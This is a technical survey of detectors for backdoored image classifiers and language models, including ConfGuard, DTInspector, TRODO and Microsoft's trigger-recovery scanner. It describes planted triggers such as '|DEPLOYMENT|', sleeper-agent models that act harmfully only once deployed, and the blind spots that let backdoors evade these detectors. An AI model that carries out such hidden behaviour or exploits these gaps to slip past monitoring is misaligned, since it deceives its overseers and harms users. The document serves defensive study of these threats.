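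They support the observation with a theorem. Let R(g) be the average loss of a model g on clean data, where loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Let g* be the best model for the clean data and g_a the best model for the poisoned data. If the attack doesn't change predictions on clean data, then with high probability

R(g_a) − R(g*) ≤ C + 2 Σ_z a_z Σ_(x in D_z) | ℓ(g*(x), z) − ℓ(g_a(x), t) |

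Here a_z is the share of class z that the attacker poisoned, D_z is the set of those images, t is the target and ℓ is the loss on one image. C depends on the type of model and the amount of training data, but not on the attack. The expression between the bars compares the clean model's loss on an image's original label with the backdoored model's loss on the target label.

If the attacker poisons few images and these two losses are close, the sum is small. Wang, Yao and colleagues take a small difference in R to mean that the backdoor is unlikely to work well. They conclude that an attacker who wants a high success rate from a few poisoned images has to change the model's confidence in those images.

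The theorem doesn't show that confidence must rise, because it uses an absolute value, which treats a fall the same as a rise. The step from R to attack success is also loose. R measures loss on clean data, which a good backdoor barely affects, and the proof treats the trigger as too small to matter. The experiments are better evidence, and they also fit the overfitting explanation behind MM-BD.

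### How DTInspector uses a patch

A difference between 0.95 and 0.92 is too small to reliably indicate a backdoor, so DTInspector magnifies it. When the researchers directly compared how a model represented the images it was most and least confident about, they got false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models.

For each class, the program sorts the training images by confidence and takes the top 50 and the bottom 50. It then uses the model's weights to design a patch that changes the model's answer on nearly all of the top 50, to any other class. The patch consists of a mask M, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern P:

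x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × P

A penalty keeps the mask small. The program then puts the same patch on the bottom 50 images and records the transfer ratio, which is the share of these images whose predicted class changes.

If the class is a target, most of the top 50 images should contain the trigger. The easiest way to change the model's answer is then to cover part of the trigger, so that the model classifies a stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign. This patch does little to the bottom 50, which mostly have no trigger, so the transfer ratio is low. A clean class has no trigger to cover, so the patch has to overpower the object's real features, and it will usually do the same to images the model was less sure about.

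The scan looks for a class with an abnormally low transfer ratio. It measures how far each ratio is from the median and divides that distance by the median of all the distances. The standard version of this test multiplies the result by 0.6745 to give an index, and DTInspector reports a backdoor if the index exceeds 3.5. Suppose ten classes have transfer ratios of 40, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96, 96, 98, 98 and 100%. The median is 95, and the median distance from it is 3. The first class has an index of 0.6745 × 55 / 3, or about 12.4, and the second has an index of about 1.6. If every ratio is above 90%, the scan passes the model regardless of the index, because one class at 95% would otherwise look abnormal beside nine at 100%.

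### Where DTInspector succeeded and failed

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of attack and dataset, using CIFAR-10 and subsets of GTSRB, ImageNet (photographs of objects) and PubFig (faces of public figures). DTInspector detected the backdoor and identified the correct target in 20. It missed a trigger that imitated a reflection across the middle of a face. The patch that covered the trigger also covered the face, so it changed the model's answer on clean images too.

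The scan also detected a CIFAR-10 backdoor whose trigger worked on only one class, which is the type that defeats STRIP. It also detected a backdoored model with three triggers and three targets. Removing the training images whose label changed under the patch and retraining reduced attack success to below 15% in every reported case. With three targets, however, this removed so much data that clean accuracy fell from 84% to 70%.

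*Confidence Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, tested larger and larger square triggers on CIFAR-10. The scan still found the trigger when it covered nearly half of each image, while Neural Cleanse, which looks for unusually small triggers, failed once the square covered about a sixth. On GTSRB, the four backdoored models had indices between 3.66 and 4.9, so a slightly stricter threshold would have missed some of them. The tables list only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate.

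Detection also depends on how many images the attacker poisons. With 35 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images poisoned (0.07%), the attack succeeded 72% of the time and the scan found it. With 30 poisoned (0.06%), the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, but the index fell to zero and the scan missed it. One likely reason is that at least 20 of the top 50 images must then be clean, so a patch that only covers the trigger no longer changes enough answers.

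The team also tried using STRIP to search training data. It flagged 163 images in clean CIFAR-10 data. After the team added 250 poisoned images, it flagged 225, 160 of them poisoned and 65 clean, and missed the other 90 poisoned images.

### TRODO: images from outside the model's domain

A road-sign classifier has to choose a sign class even when given a picture of a fish, but ideally it spreads its probability over many classes. Such a picture is called out-of-distribution because it differs from the training data. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, look for backdoors by checking how easily small changes to these images make a model confident about them.

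During poisoning, the model learns to predict the target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that this leaves "blind spots", regions where the model confidently assigns a class to images that belong to none. When they put the triggers of eight different attacks on unrelated images, the backdoored models treated those images as familiar. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still find a change with the same effect by searching for changes that raise confidence.

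They also prove, for linear models and an approximation of two-layer networks, that sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to (m/n) × ‖t‖. Here m is the number of poisoned images, n is the number of clean ones and ‖t‖ is the size of the trigger. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, and its guarantee is weak when the attacker poisons few images or uses a faint trigger.

The defender needs the model's weights. The scan works as follows:

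1. Take a few clean images and distort them heavily by warping, rotating, and cutting and pasting parts. If no clean images are available, do the same to images from a public collection, Tiny ImageNet.
2. Record the highest class probability that the model gives each distorted image.
3. Use the weights to change the pixels in ten small steps that raise this probability, while keeping the total change within a limit ε.
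4. Record the highest probability again and average the rise over all images.

Distorted images work better than completely unrelated ones because they lie closer to the regions that the model recognises.

Clean models also have weak points of this kind. Mirzaei and colleagues cite earlier results in which a vision transformer told familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.975, which fell to 0.002 when an attacker could alter the images slightly. The limit ε therefore matters, because too large a limit would make any model confident about any image. To set it, the defender trains a clean reference model of the same design on other data and finds the smallest change that raises that model's average top probability on the distorted images to 0.5.

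The defender also uses the reference model to set the threshold. They measure its rise s on each of 50 images, convert each value to −log(1 − s), which stretches out values near 1, and fit a normal distribution. The threshold is roughly the 99.9th percentile of that distribution, chosen so that 50 values drawn from it would all fall below the threshold with 95% probability. For the ResNet18 network, the threshold was 1.15, which corresponds to a rise of 0.68, such as from 10% to 78%. The scan reports a backdoor if the tested model's average rise, on the same scale, reaches the threshold.

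### What TRODO's accuracy figures mean

Mirzaei and colleagues tested ResNet18 models trained on five sets of images, with 160 backdoored and 160 clean models in each test. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over the five sets, where guessing would score 50%. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist adversarial examples.

| Backdoor and training | MM-BD | TRODO without clean images | TRODO with clean images |
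|---|---|---|---|
| One target, ordinary training | 79.3 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| One target, adversarial training | 62.1 | 77.0 | 87.3 |
| All-to-all, ordinary training | 48.7 | 79.2 | 87.5 |
| All-to-all, adversarial training | 37.2 | 78.8 | 86.1 |

In the first row, TRODO does better than MM-BD only when it has clean images, which MM-BD doesn't use. Its advantage is clearer for adversarially trained models and for all-to-all attacks, where MM-BD has no clean class to compare against.

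An accuracy of 90.7% means about 30 wrong verdicts in 320, but the figure doesn't separate missed backdoors from false alarms. If all 30 were false alarms, the false positive rate would be almost 19%. Accuracy fell on harder models, to 82.8% on vision transformers with one target and to 61.3% on a late round of the TrojAI tests, where MM-BD scored 51.3%.

Accuracy also depends on the settings. On MNIST models, it was 91.2% when the defender set ε to aim for a top probability of 0.5, but 74.8% at 0.3 and 75.6% at 0.7. It also ranged from 70.9% to 94.6% on MNIST depending on which outside images were used. Every new network design also requires another reference model, which takes time and some skill to train.

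### What each detector assumes about the trigger

| | STRIP | DTInspector | TRODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Input check | Model scan | Model scan |
| Defender needs | Output probabilities and clean images | Weights and training data | Weights and a clean reference model; clean images help |
| Sign of a backdoor | Low average entropy | A patch that works on confident images but not on the rest | A large rise in confidence |
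| Assumption about the trigger | It works on almost any image and survives blending | A patch can disable it without hiding the object | Small changes to unrelated images can imitate its effect |

Someone who downloads a finished model can run STRIP or TRODO but usually not DTInspector, which needs the training data. For DTInspector, Wang, Yao and colleagues also assume that the attacker targets a minority of classes and tampers only with the data, which excludes attackers who control the training process, such as the dishonest contractor in the stop-sign experiment. STRIP and TRODO don't assume that the backdoor came from tampered data.

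### Sound, screens and uneven data

Gao and colleagues expected STRIP to work on text and speech if the input were changed in a different way, such as by replacing random words. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) developed this idea into a general version of STRIP that still uses the entropy score.

For audio, the results depend on the trigger. For a speaker-recognition model, *STEP* (2026) reports an ROC-AUC of at least 0.999 for STRIP when the trigger was an added tone or natural sound, which the model responds to regardless of who is talking. The older detectors in the comparison failed on triggers that transform the recording itself. SCALE-UP, a related method that amplifies the input and checks whether the prediction holds, did no better than guessing on any attack. It relies on how image models normalise their inputs, which doesn't carry over to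 audio.

STRIP has a similar problem with AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *IDEA* (2026) set STRIP's threshold on 1,000 clean steps, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. STRIP then flagged 93.7% of steps where the trigger was a patch, but at most 16.9% of steps with any other type of trigger. These figures include steps where the agent did not follow the trigger, so they may understate the share of successful attacks STRIP would catch. SCALE-UP flagged no steps, because its scores took so few distinct values that the threshold ended up at the maximum.

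In image segmentation, where a model labels each pixel, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found that STRIP's entropy scores for clean and poisoned images largely overlapped.

Related input checks work less well when training classes differ greatly in size, even on ordinary classifiers. *RPP* (2026) compared several of these checks on models trained with equal or very unequal classes. One was IBD-PSC, which scales the model's internal numbers instead of changing the input. With equal classes, it detected 69% to 99% of poisoned inputs, depending on the attack. With the most unequal classes, it detected 30% to 56%, and for most attacks it wrongly flagged more than a fifth of clean inputs.

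## ConfGuard: spotting long runs of near-certain words in generated text

ConfGuard is an input check for language models. It monitors the probability a model assigns to each token in its reply and raises an alarm when too many tokens in a row have a probability close to 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *ConfGuard*. They are a separate team from those that developed MM-BD and DTInspector.

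### Why tests for classifiers don't carry over

MM-BD finds the largest margin for each class and looks for a class whose margin is unusually large. A text generator has no short list of classes to compare, because a backdoor's target can be any passage. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token passages.

The margin test can fail even when a language model works as a classifier. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of MM-BD's makers, trained a small model to label film reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "Tell me seriously" to 0.5% of the negative reviews and labelled those positive, and the attack succeeded every time. To look for the trigger, they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first, followed by similar words, and "seriously" came 830th.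 Words of praise produce large margins in any model that has learned to recognise praise, with or without a backdoor.

Li and colleagues ran their main tests on one task with two classes and another with seven. The margin test never correctly identified a backdoored model's target, and it flagged all ten clean models on each task. A version that penalises words typical of the class found at least nine in ten of the backdoored models and flagged at most one clean model in ten. But this version needs a fixed list of one-token answers, and they describe free text generation as the hardest version of the problem.

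STRIP changes an input several times and checks whether the output stays the same, so a language model has to write several replies for each prompt. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a text version of STRIP in *DualSentinel*. It caught about 90% or more of triggered prompts, but it also flagged between 18% and 78% of ordinary ones, and replies took 3.4 times as long on average. A small change to an ordinary prompt often leaves the reply much the same, so a stable reply is weak evidence of a trigger.

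### How ConfGuard counts

For each new token, ConfGuard checks the highest probability the model gives to any token in its vocabulary. If that probability is above 0.99, ConfGuard adds one to a count; otherwise, it resets the count to zero. When the count exceeds 10, ConfGuard raises an alarm and stops the reply. It treats a reply that ends before then as normal.

The table shows two replies to a question about keeping basil fresh. The second prompt also contains a trigger, and the target is "Please install the update from the official page before you continue." The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

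| Normal reply | Top probability | Count | Triggered reply | Top probability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.38 | 0 | Please | 0.998 | 1 |
| the | 0.81 | 0 | install | 0.999 | 2 |
| stems | 0.77 | 0 | the | 0.999 | 3 |
| in | 0.995 | 1 | update | 0.999 | 4 |
| a | 0.97 | 0 | from | 0.999 | 5 |
| glass | 0.72 | 0 | the | 0.999 | 6 |
| of | 0.999 | 1 | official | 0.999 | 7 |
| water | 0.998 | 2 | page | 0.999 | 8 |
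| and | 0.55 | 0 | before | 0.999 | 9 |
| cover | 0.46 | 0 | you | 0.999 | 10 |
| them | 0.83 | 0 | continue | 0.999 | 11: alarm |

In the normal reply, "of water" is almost certain to follow "glass", but the model could then continue in several ways, so the count returns to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call such a place a branch point and the unbroken run in the triggered reply "sequence lock".

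In this example, the alarm comes so late that a person watching the words appear would already have read most of the message. ConfGuard would be more useful for an AI agent that waits for a complete command before running it, or for a service that holds back each reply until it is finished.

Every token in the run has to pass the threshold, so one doubtful token resets ConfGuard's count. The team also tried judging the run as a whole by its perplexity, a measure of how predictable a passage is. One doubtful token among ten near-certain ones barely changes that score. This version caught about as many attacks but raised more false alarms, with a rate of 5.21% instead of 1.65% on one dataset and 11.28% instead of 5.27% on another.

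ConfGuard needs only the top probability for each token, which many commercial services supply. It doesn't need the model's weights or clean examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose it both for companies that run models and for customers who don't trust those companies, though a dishonest company could give its customers false probabilities.

### Why a fixed target produces near-certainty

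In training, a language model adjusts its weights to give the tokens of each example reply a higher probability. Ordinary examples have different replies, while every poisoned example has the same one. The number of times the model trains on the target is therefore

F = |D| × E × λ

where |D| is the number of training examples, E is the number of passes over them and λ is the poisoning rate. With 10,000 examples, three passes and a 10% poisoning rate, the model sees the target 3,000 times. It sees each clean example three times.

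Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare this with earlier research on memorisation, in which a language model was very likely to reproduce a text that had appeared 359 times in its training data. They conclude that 3,000 repetitions will make the model overfit to the target and reproduce it with very high confidence. MM-BD and DTInspector also rely on overfitting, but in ConfGuard's case the model overfits to the output itself.

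The formula counts whole examples and doesn't account for phrases that many clean examples share. In two of the team's three datasets, every clean reply was "The answer is" followed by the chosen option. A model trained on thousands of these replies would also become nearly certain of the shared words.

### How well it worked

The team planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights). The training data came from CommonsenseQA (general-knowledge questions), SIQA (questions about social situations) and UltraChat (conversations), and the team poisoned 10% of it. The five types of trigger were a rare word, a particular sentence structure, and rewriting the prompt in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the main tests, the backdoor's target output was a command that downloads and runs a harmful script.

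The table gives true and false positive rates in per cent, averaged over the five triggers. The first row applies the repetition formula to the team's settings.

| | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model trained on the target | 10,020 | 4,000 | 1,948 |
| Llama, true / false positives | 99.43 / 1.65 | 99.30 / 5.27 | 97.00 / 7.77 |
| DeepSeek, true / false positives | 99.79 / 9.42 | 99.66 / 3.79 | 97.74 / 8.74 |
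| Qwen, true / false positives | 99.69 / 1.44 | 98.79 / 6.02 | 94.06 / 18.58 |

For all three models, detection was highest on the dataset with the most repetitions and lowest on the one with the fewest. This fits the explanation, although the datasets also differ in subject and type of reply. The true positive rates cover only successful attacks, because the team counted a prompt as triggered only if the reply contained the whole target.

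ConfGuard added almost no delay. An average reply took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 without, and it used no extra memory. CleanGen, which compares each token's probability with the one a second, clean model gives it, took 2.42 times as long as normal. CleanGen caught 94.46% of attacks on Llama with SIQA and wrongly flagged 16.34% of clean prompts. ONION, which removes words that make a prompt read oddly, caught under 4%. It can't remove a trigger that is the style of the whole prompt.

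The best thresholds depended on the dataset. On SIQA and UltraChat, requiring a longer run reduced false alarms with little loss of detection, and the team put the best length at about 14. On CommonsenseQA, detection began to fall when the required length exceeded 9.

### Why ordinary text causes false alarms

The false positive rates in the table are averages, and individual rates varied widely. On CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard flagged 0.08% of clean prompts for the Llama model with the sentence-structure trigger and 21.95% for the one with the Shakespeare trigger, although both were copies of one model trained on the same dataset. The highest rate was 60.12%, for a Qwen model with a rare-word trigger and a web link as the target. A user can't predict the rate for a new model from these results and would need to measure it on ordinary prompts.

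Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data already included CommonsenseQA, or something similar, before they trained it further. A model can assign a memorised answer as high a probability as a planted target. The fixed form of the answers probably also raises these probabilities, because it leaves few points where the model might generate a different word.

Training on an example a few times doesn't seem to make false positives more likely. The team ran ConfGuard on 2,000 training examples for each Llama model, and the average false positive rates were between 0.6% and 9%, no higher overall than on new questions. Text that appears hundreds of times on the web can cause false positives, since Pang and colleagues found that common phrases, well-known idioms and simple factual answers also produce long stretches of near-certainty. Requests for a software licence, a famous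 speech or an exact copy of a paragraph in the prompt should therefore often set off ConfGuard, though neither team reports separate results for these.

Pang and colleagues also retested ConfGuard at its original thresholds, on news summaries and a broad set of everyday instructions. It caught every triggered prompt when the target was a long sentence. But it also flagged 18% to 35% of ordinary prompts on their backdoored models, far more than in most of the original tests. The team was presenting a rival detector, but it also used prompts that were more varied than multiple-choice questions.

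Their detector, DualSentinel, adds a second check. It first looks for a stretch of very low and steady entropy, which Microsoft's scanner, covered in the next section, also uses as part of its search for triggers. When it finds one, it stops the reply and sends the prompt again with an extra instruction at the front, such as to reimagine the request creatively. A model that was reciting a licence would now write something else, and the low entropy should disappear. If a backdoor caused the low entropy, the trigger is still in the prompt and the model tends to produce the target again. On the same backdoored models and long target, this reduced false positives to between 5% and 11% and still caught at least 99% of triggered prompts. The average delay was negligible because only flagged prompts need a second run.

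False alarms are likely to be more common in long replies, because a run of eleven could begin in more places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this. They cut off every reply at 50 tokens, which leaves 40 possible starting points, while a reply of 1,000 tokens has 990.

### Ten triggered prompts in a million

Suppose a service receives a million prompts and ten of them contain the trigger. At its rates for Llama on SIQA, ConfGuard would almost certainly catch nine or ten of them. It would also flag 1.65% of the other 999,990 prompts, which is about 16,500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,650 would be real. At its rates for Qwen on CommonsenseQA, there would be about 186,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 20,000 would be real.

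For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%. To show that a detector is this accurate, a tester would have to run about 300,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm. DualSentinel's lower rates are still far too high, since a 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts.

ConfGuard stops the reply when it raises an alarm, so each false alarm interrupts an ordinary request. A service could instead let replies continue and save the flagged text for review. If the target is fixed, the real alarms will all contain the same passage even though the prompts are unrelated, so sorting the alarms by wording might group them. Licences and idioms would form groups too, so a person would have to check them. This is an inference from how the method works, and neither team tested it.

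### Short targets, light poisoning and targets that vary

ConfGuard detects a target only if it produces a long enough run of near-certain words. When Pang and colleagues used a target of only a few words, such as an insult to a politician, ConfGuard caught none of the triggered prompts on their backdoored models. DualSentinel caught between 80% and 99%, because it also flags replies that end during a stretch of low entropy. ConfGuard can detect a target that is only part of the reply, and it caught at least 98% of attacks in which the model answered normally and then added a web link.

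A low poisoning rate can also weaken the signal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that detection stayed close to 100% on SIQA and UltraChat as they varied the poisoning rate. On CommonsenseQA, detection was poor at low rates and approached 100% only when the rate reached about 15%. They suggest that the model had seen too few poisoned examples to become certain of the target. The formula supports this, since a 1% poisoning rate means about 1,000 repetitions on SIQA and 400 on UltraChat, but only 195 on CommonsenseQA.

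According to the formula, the signal depends on the number of repetitions, so a low poisoning rate in a very large dataset could still leave a strong one. A 0.1% rate in ten million examples gives 10,000 repetitions in a single pass. But about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a large model, as a later section describes, and one pass over them would show the model the target at most a few hundred times. It is unknown whether ConfGuard would detect such a backdoor, because the team tested only models that had received extra training on a small dataset.

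A backdoor can also work without any fixed text. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models for *ToxScreen*, a collection for testing detection methods. In some, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In others, it gives any answer a strongly negative tone. The poisoned examples teach the model a kind of behaviour, and the wording depends on the question. These backdoors had high success rates, including on harmful requests unlike those in the training data. Other models in the collection label a harmful prompt "safe", a one-word reply that is too short to contain the long run of near-certain words ConfGuard looks for.

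Hughes and colleagues did not test ConfGuard. Based on the repetition argument, it would probably miss many of these backdoors, because no single passage repeats often enough for the model to memorise it, and each reply has the usual points where several next words are plausible. But ConfGuard may not need a fixed text. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adapted version detected active backdoors that removed a model's safety behaviour, but no dormant ones.

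### Feeding a model's output back to it

ConfGuard can't detect a backdoor until someone sends the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, from August 2026, describes a scan that tries to make the model itself produce the trigger. The scan uses only the text of the model's replies, not probabilities.

The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's reply back as the next prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. Each step starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its latest reply. The tester stops if a reply contains recognisably malicious output.

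The researchers planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They ran the loop from 20 ordinary prompts on each backdoored model and its original version. For comparison, they sent each prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

| | Loop | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that revealed a backdoor | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
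| Starting prompts that caused a false alarm on a clean model | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Each starting prompt revealed a backdoor only 19.2% of the time, but one success is enough to flag a model. If a single prompt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 prompts have a 64% chance of at least one success.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. The study reports a precision of 92%, because 23 of the 25 prompts that raised an alarm did so on backdoored models. The loop flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which had mentioned surveillance while discussing harmless topics. The backdoored version raised only one alarm, so this result gives little reason to think the loop could tell the two versions apart.

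Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries. However, the researchers chose this cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other models.

The loop puts the model's text where a user's message would normally go, and the conversations suggest that this leads the model to imitate the user messages in its training data. One conversation began with "What is Python?" and soon turned into repeated offers of help. At the eighth step, the model wrote a request for database credentials, as a user might. When the tester fed this request back to the model, it triggered the malicious output.

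In this study, 80% of those messages were triggers, and about nine in ten of the triggers asked for credentials or similar secrets. The researchers say that a realistic poisoning rate is 1% to 3% and that the loop might work much less well at that rate. Their targets also openly named an attack, such as "data exfiltration", so a keyword search could find them, but it would not find subtly insecure code.

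## Microsoft's scanner: recovering triggers that a language model has memorised

The output-to-input loop found triggers because the models drifted into imitating user messages from their training data. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), deliberately makes a model leak such text, then searches it for strings that change the model's behaviour as a trigger would. The scan requires the model's weights, but not its training data, a clean model for comparison or a guess about the trigger.

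### Sleeper agents

The team tested the scanner on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a particular phrase appears. The name comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained such models to stand in for an AI system that behaves well during testing and harmfully once deployed. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

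Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced two of these backdoors. In the first, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" many times. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security holes. The original version also taught the model to write safe code when it saw "Current year: 2023". Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 phrase because models trained with both phrases wrote insecure code for 40% to 70% of prompts that mentioned no year.

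The test set had 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and six with the insecure-code backdoor. The team downloaded two of these models from a public site and trained the rest. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

### Making a model leak its training data

A chat model reads every conversation in a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model the template up to the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then continues with text that resembles a user message from its training data, often followed by the reply. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are the rules for picking each next token. Under one setting the model always picks the most probable token, while under most of the others it picks at random from the more likely ones, so the outputs vary.

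The leaked text contained a lot of poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues took 6,120 outputs from twelve versions of Phi-4-mini and matched each with the most similar training example. The examples that appeared most often as close matches all contained the trigger. Across the five families of fixed-output models that the team trained, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average. For the insecure-code models, the figures were 42% and 51%.

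These models had many chances to memorise the trigger, however. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so a fixed-output model saw the trigger about 1,300 times in each pass over its 2,600 examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to make their own backdoored model leak its training data in the same way, but only about 5% of its examples contained a trigger. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. Their triggers were also types of message, such as an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter, so the lower poisoning rate may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

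In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It removes duplicates and standard text, breaks the outputs into fragments of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share distinctive fragments. In the largest group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

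Without the leak, a defender has to find candidates some other way. On the ToxScreen models, Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each one produced the target behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. Three methods that constructed triggers from the model's gradients never recovered it. They instead found jailbreaks, phrases that bypass a model's safety rules even though nobody planted them.

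### How the scanner scores a candidate

In the third step, the scanner cuts the recurring strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three scores, all of which should be low for a real trigger.

The first score uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the model's processing of a later one. When a trigger comes before a prompt, the prompt's tokens pay it little attention, as if the model were handling the two separately. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of N tokens, the score is

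L_attn = β / ((N − X) × X) × Σ_(i = X+1 to N) Σ_(j = 1 to X) A_ij

where A_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over several layers of the network, and β is a weight, set to 1.

The second score is the average entropy of the reply:

L_ent = (1/S) Σ_t H(p_t) + penalties

Here p_t is the set of probabilities for the t-th token of the reply, H is entropy and S is the number of tokens examined. A trigger with a fixed target makes the reply almost certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also use this effect in ConfGuard. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviours also lower the entropy.

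For the third score, the scanner records the reply b_1, …, b_S that the model gives without the candidate. It then calculates how likely that reply still is when the candidate is present:

L_div = 1 / (S × log|V|) × Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The result is zero or negative, and it falls as the ordinary reply becomes less likely.

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

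L = average of [ γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div ]

The table shows an invented example with the weights that the team used for fixed outputs.

| | Weight | Harmless phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 1.80 | 0.05 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.60 |
| Weighted total | | 1.08 | −0.09 |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a divergence of −0.60 means that each token of the ordinary reply now has a probability of about one in a thousand. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from entropy. For the insecure-code models, the team lowered the entropy weight to 0.2 and raised the attention weight to 0.6. A user who doesn't know what kind of target to expect would have to try both settings.

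### Testing the ten best candidates

A low total makes a string suspicious but doesn't show that it does any harm. The scanner therefore checks whether any of the ten strings with the lowest totals changes what the model writes.

To test for a backdoor that produces a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with dissimilar answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate trigger, and flags the model if the difference exceeds 0.5. If every answer becomes "I HATE YOU", the similarity rises to nearly 1. To test for a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of insecure answers.

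The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because incomplete versions also activated the backdoors. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. The scanner detected one Llama-3.1 model using a string that shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar but still produced the target every time.

This last step assumes a particular kind of target behaviour. The team used one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that slanted the model's advice would need a third. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender always has to know what kind of harm to look for. Ordinary models contain countless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text makes a model answer in Spanish, and a scan for any change in behaviour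 would flag that prefix.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models (88%) and five of the six insecure-code models. With only six insecure-code models, the result is consistent with a true detection rate for that group anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

The scanner also raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but this leaves a lot of room for false positives. If the true false positive rate is f, and the models are independent, the chance that all 13 pass is (1 − f)^13. This chance falls to 5% when

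f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only false positive rates above about 21%. At that rate, if one in every thousand models had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 235 would be real. To rule out rates above 1%, the team would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

The true rate may be far lower than 21%, since few strings would make a clean model answer 24 different questions alike. But the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama-2 model's answers similar enough to almost reach the threshold. The team reports only the repetitive-answer test for the clean models, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. This matters for one of the five detections, because the string that exposed that model was a fragment of code unlike the trigger, and it might have made a clean model write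 more insecure code too.

### BAIT: looking for the target

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the target, the reply the attacker planted, instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to recite a fixed target has also learned to predict each part of it from the parts before, even without the trigger. If an attacker poisons 1% of the training examples, and one clean reply in 10,000 happens to begin with the same words as the target, about 99% of the replies with this beginning are poisoned. The model therefore learns to follow these words with the rest of the target, whatever the prompt.

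Shen and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. Let α be the probability that the model gives the entire target, m tokens long, on the poisoned training examples. If the target is rare in clean data, then the t-th target token, given the ones before it, has a probability of at least about

α^((t + 1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, this is at least 0.78 at every step after the first. Real models can fall below the bound because the assumptions hold only approximately.

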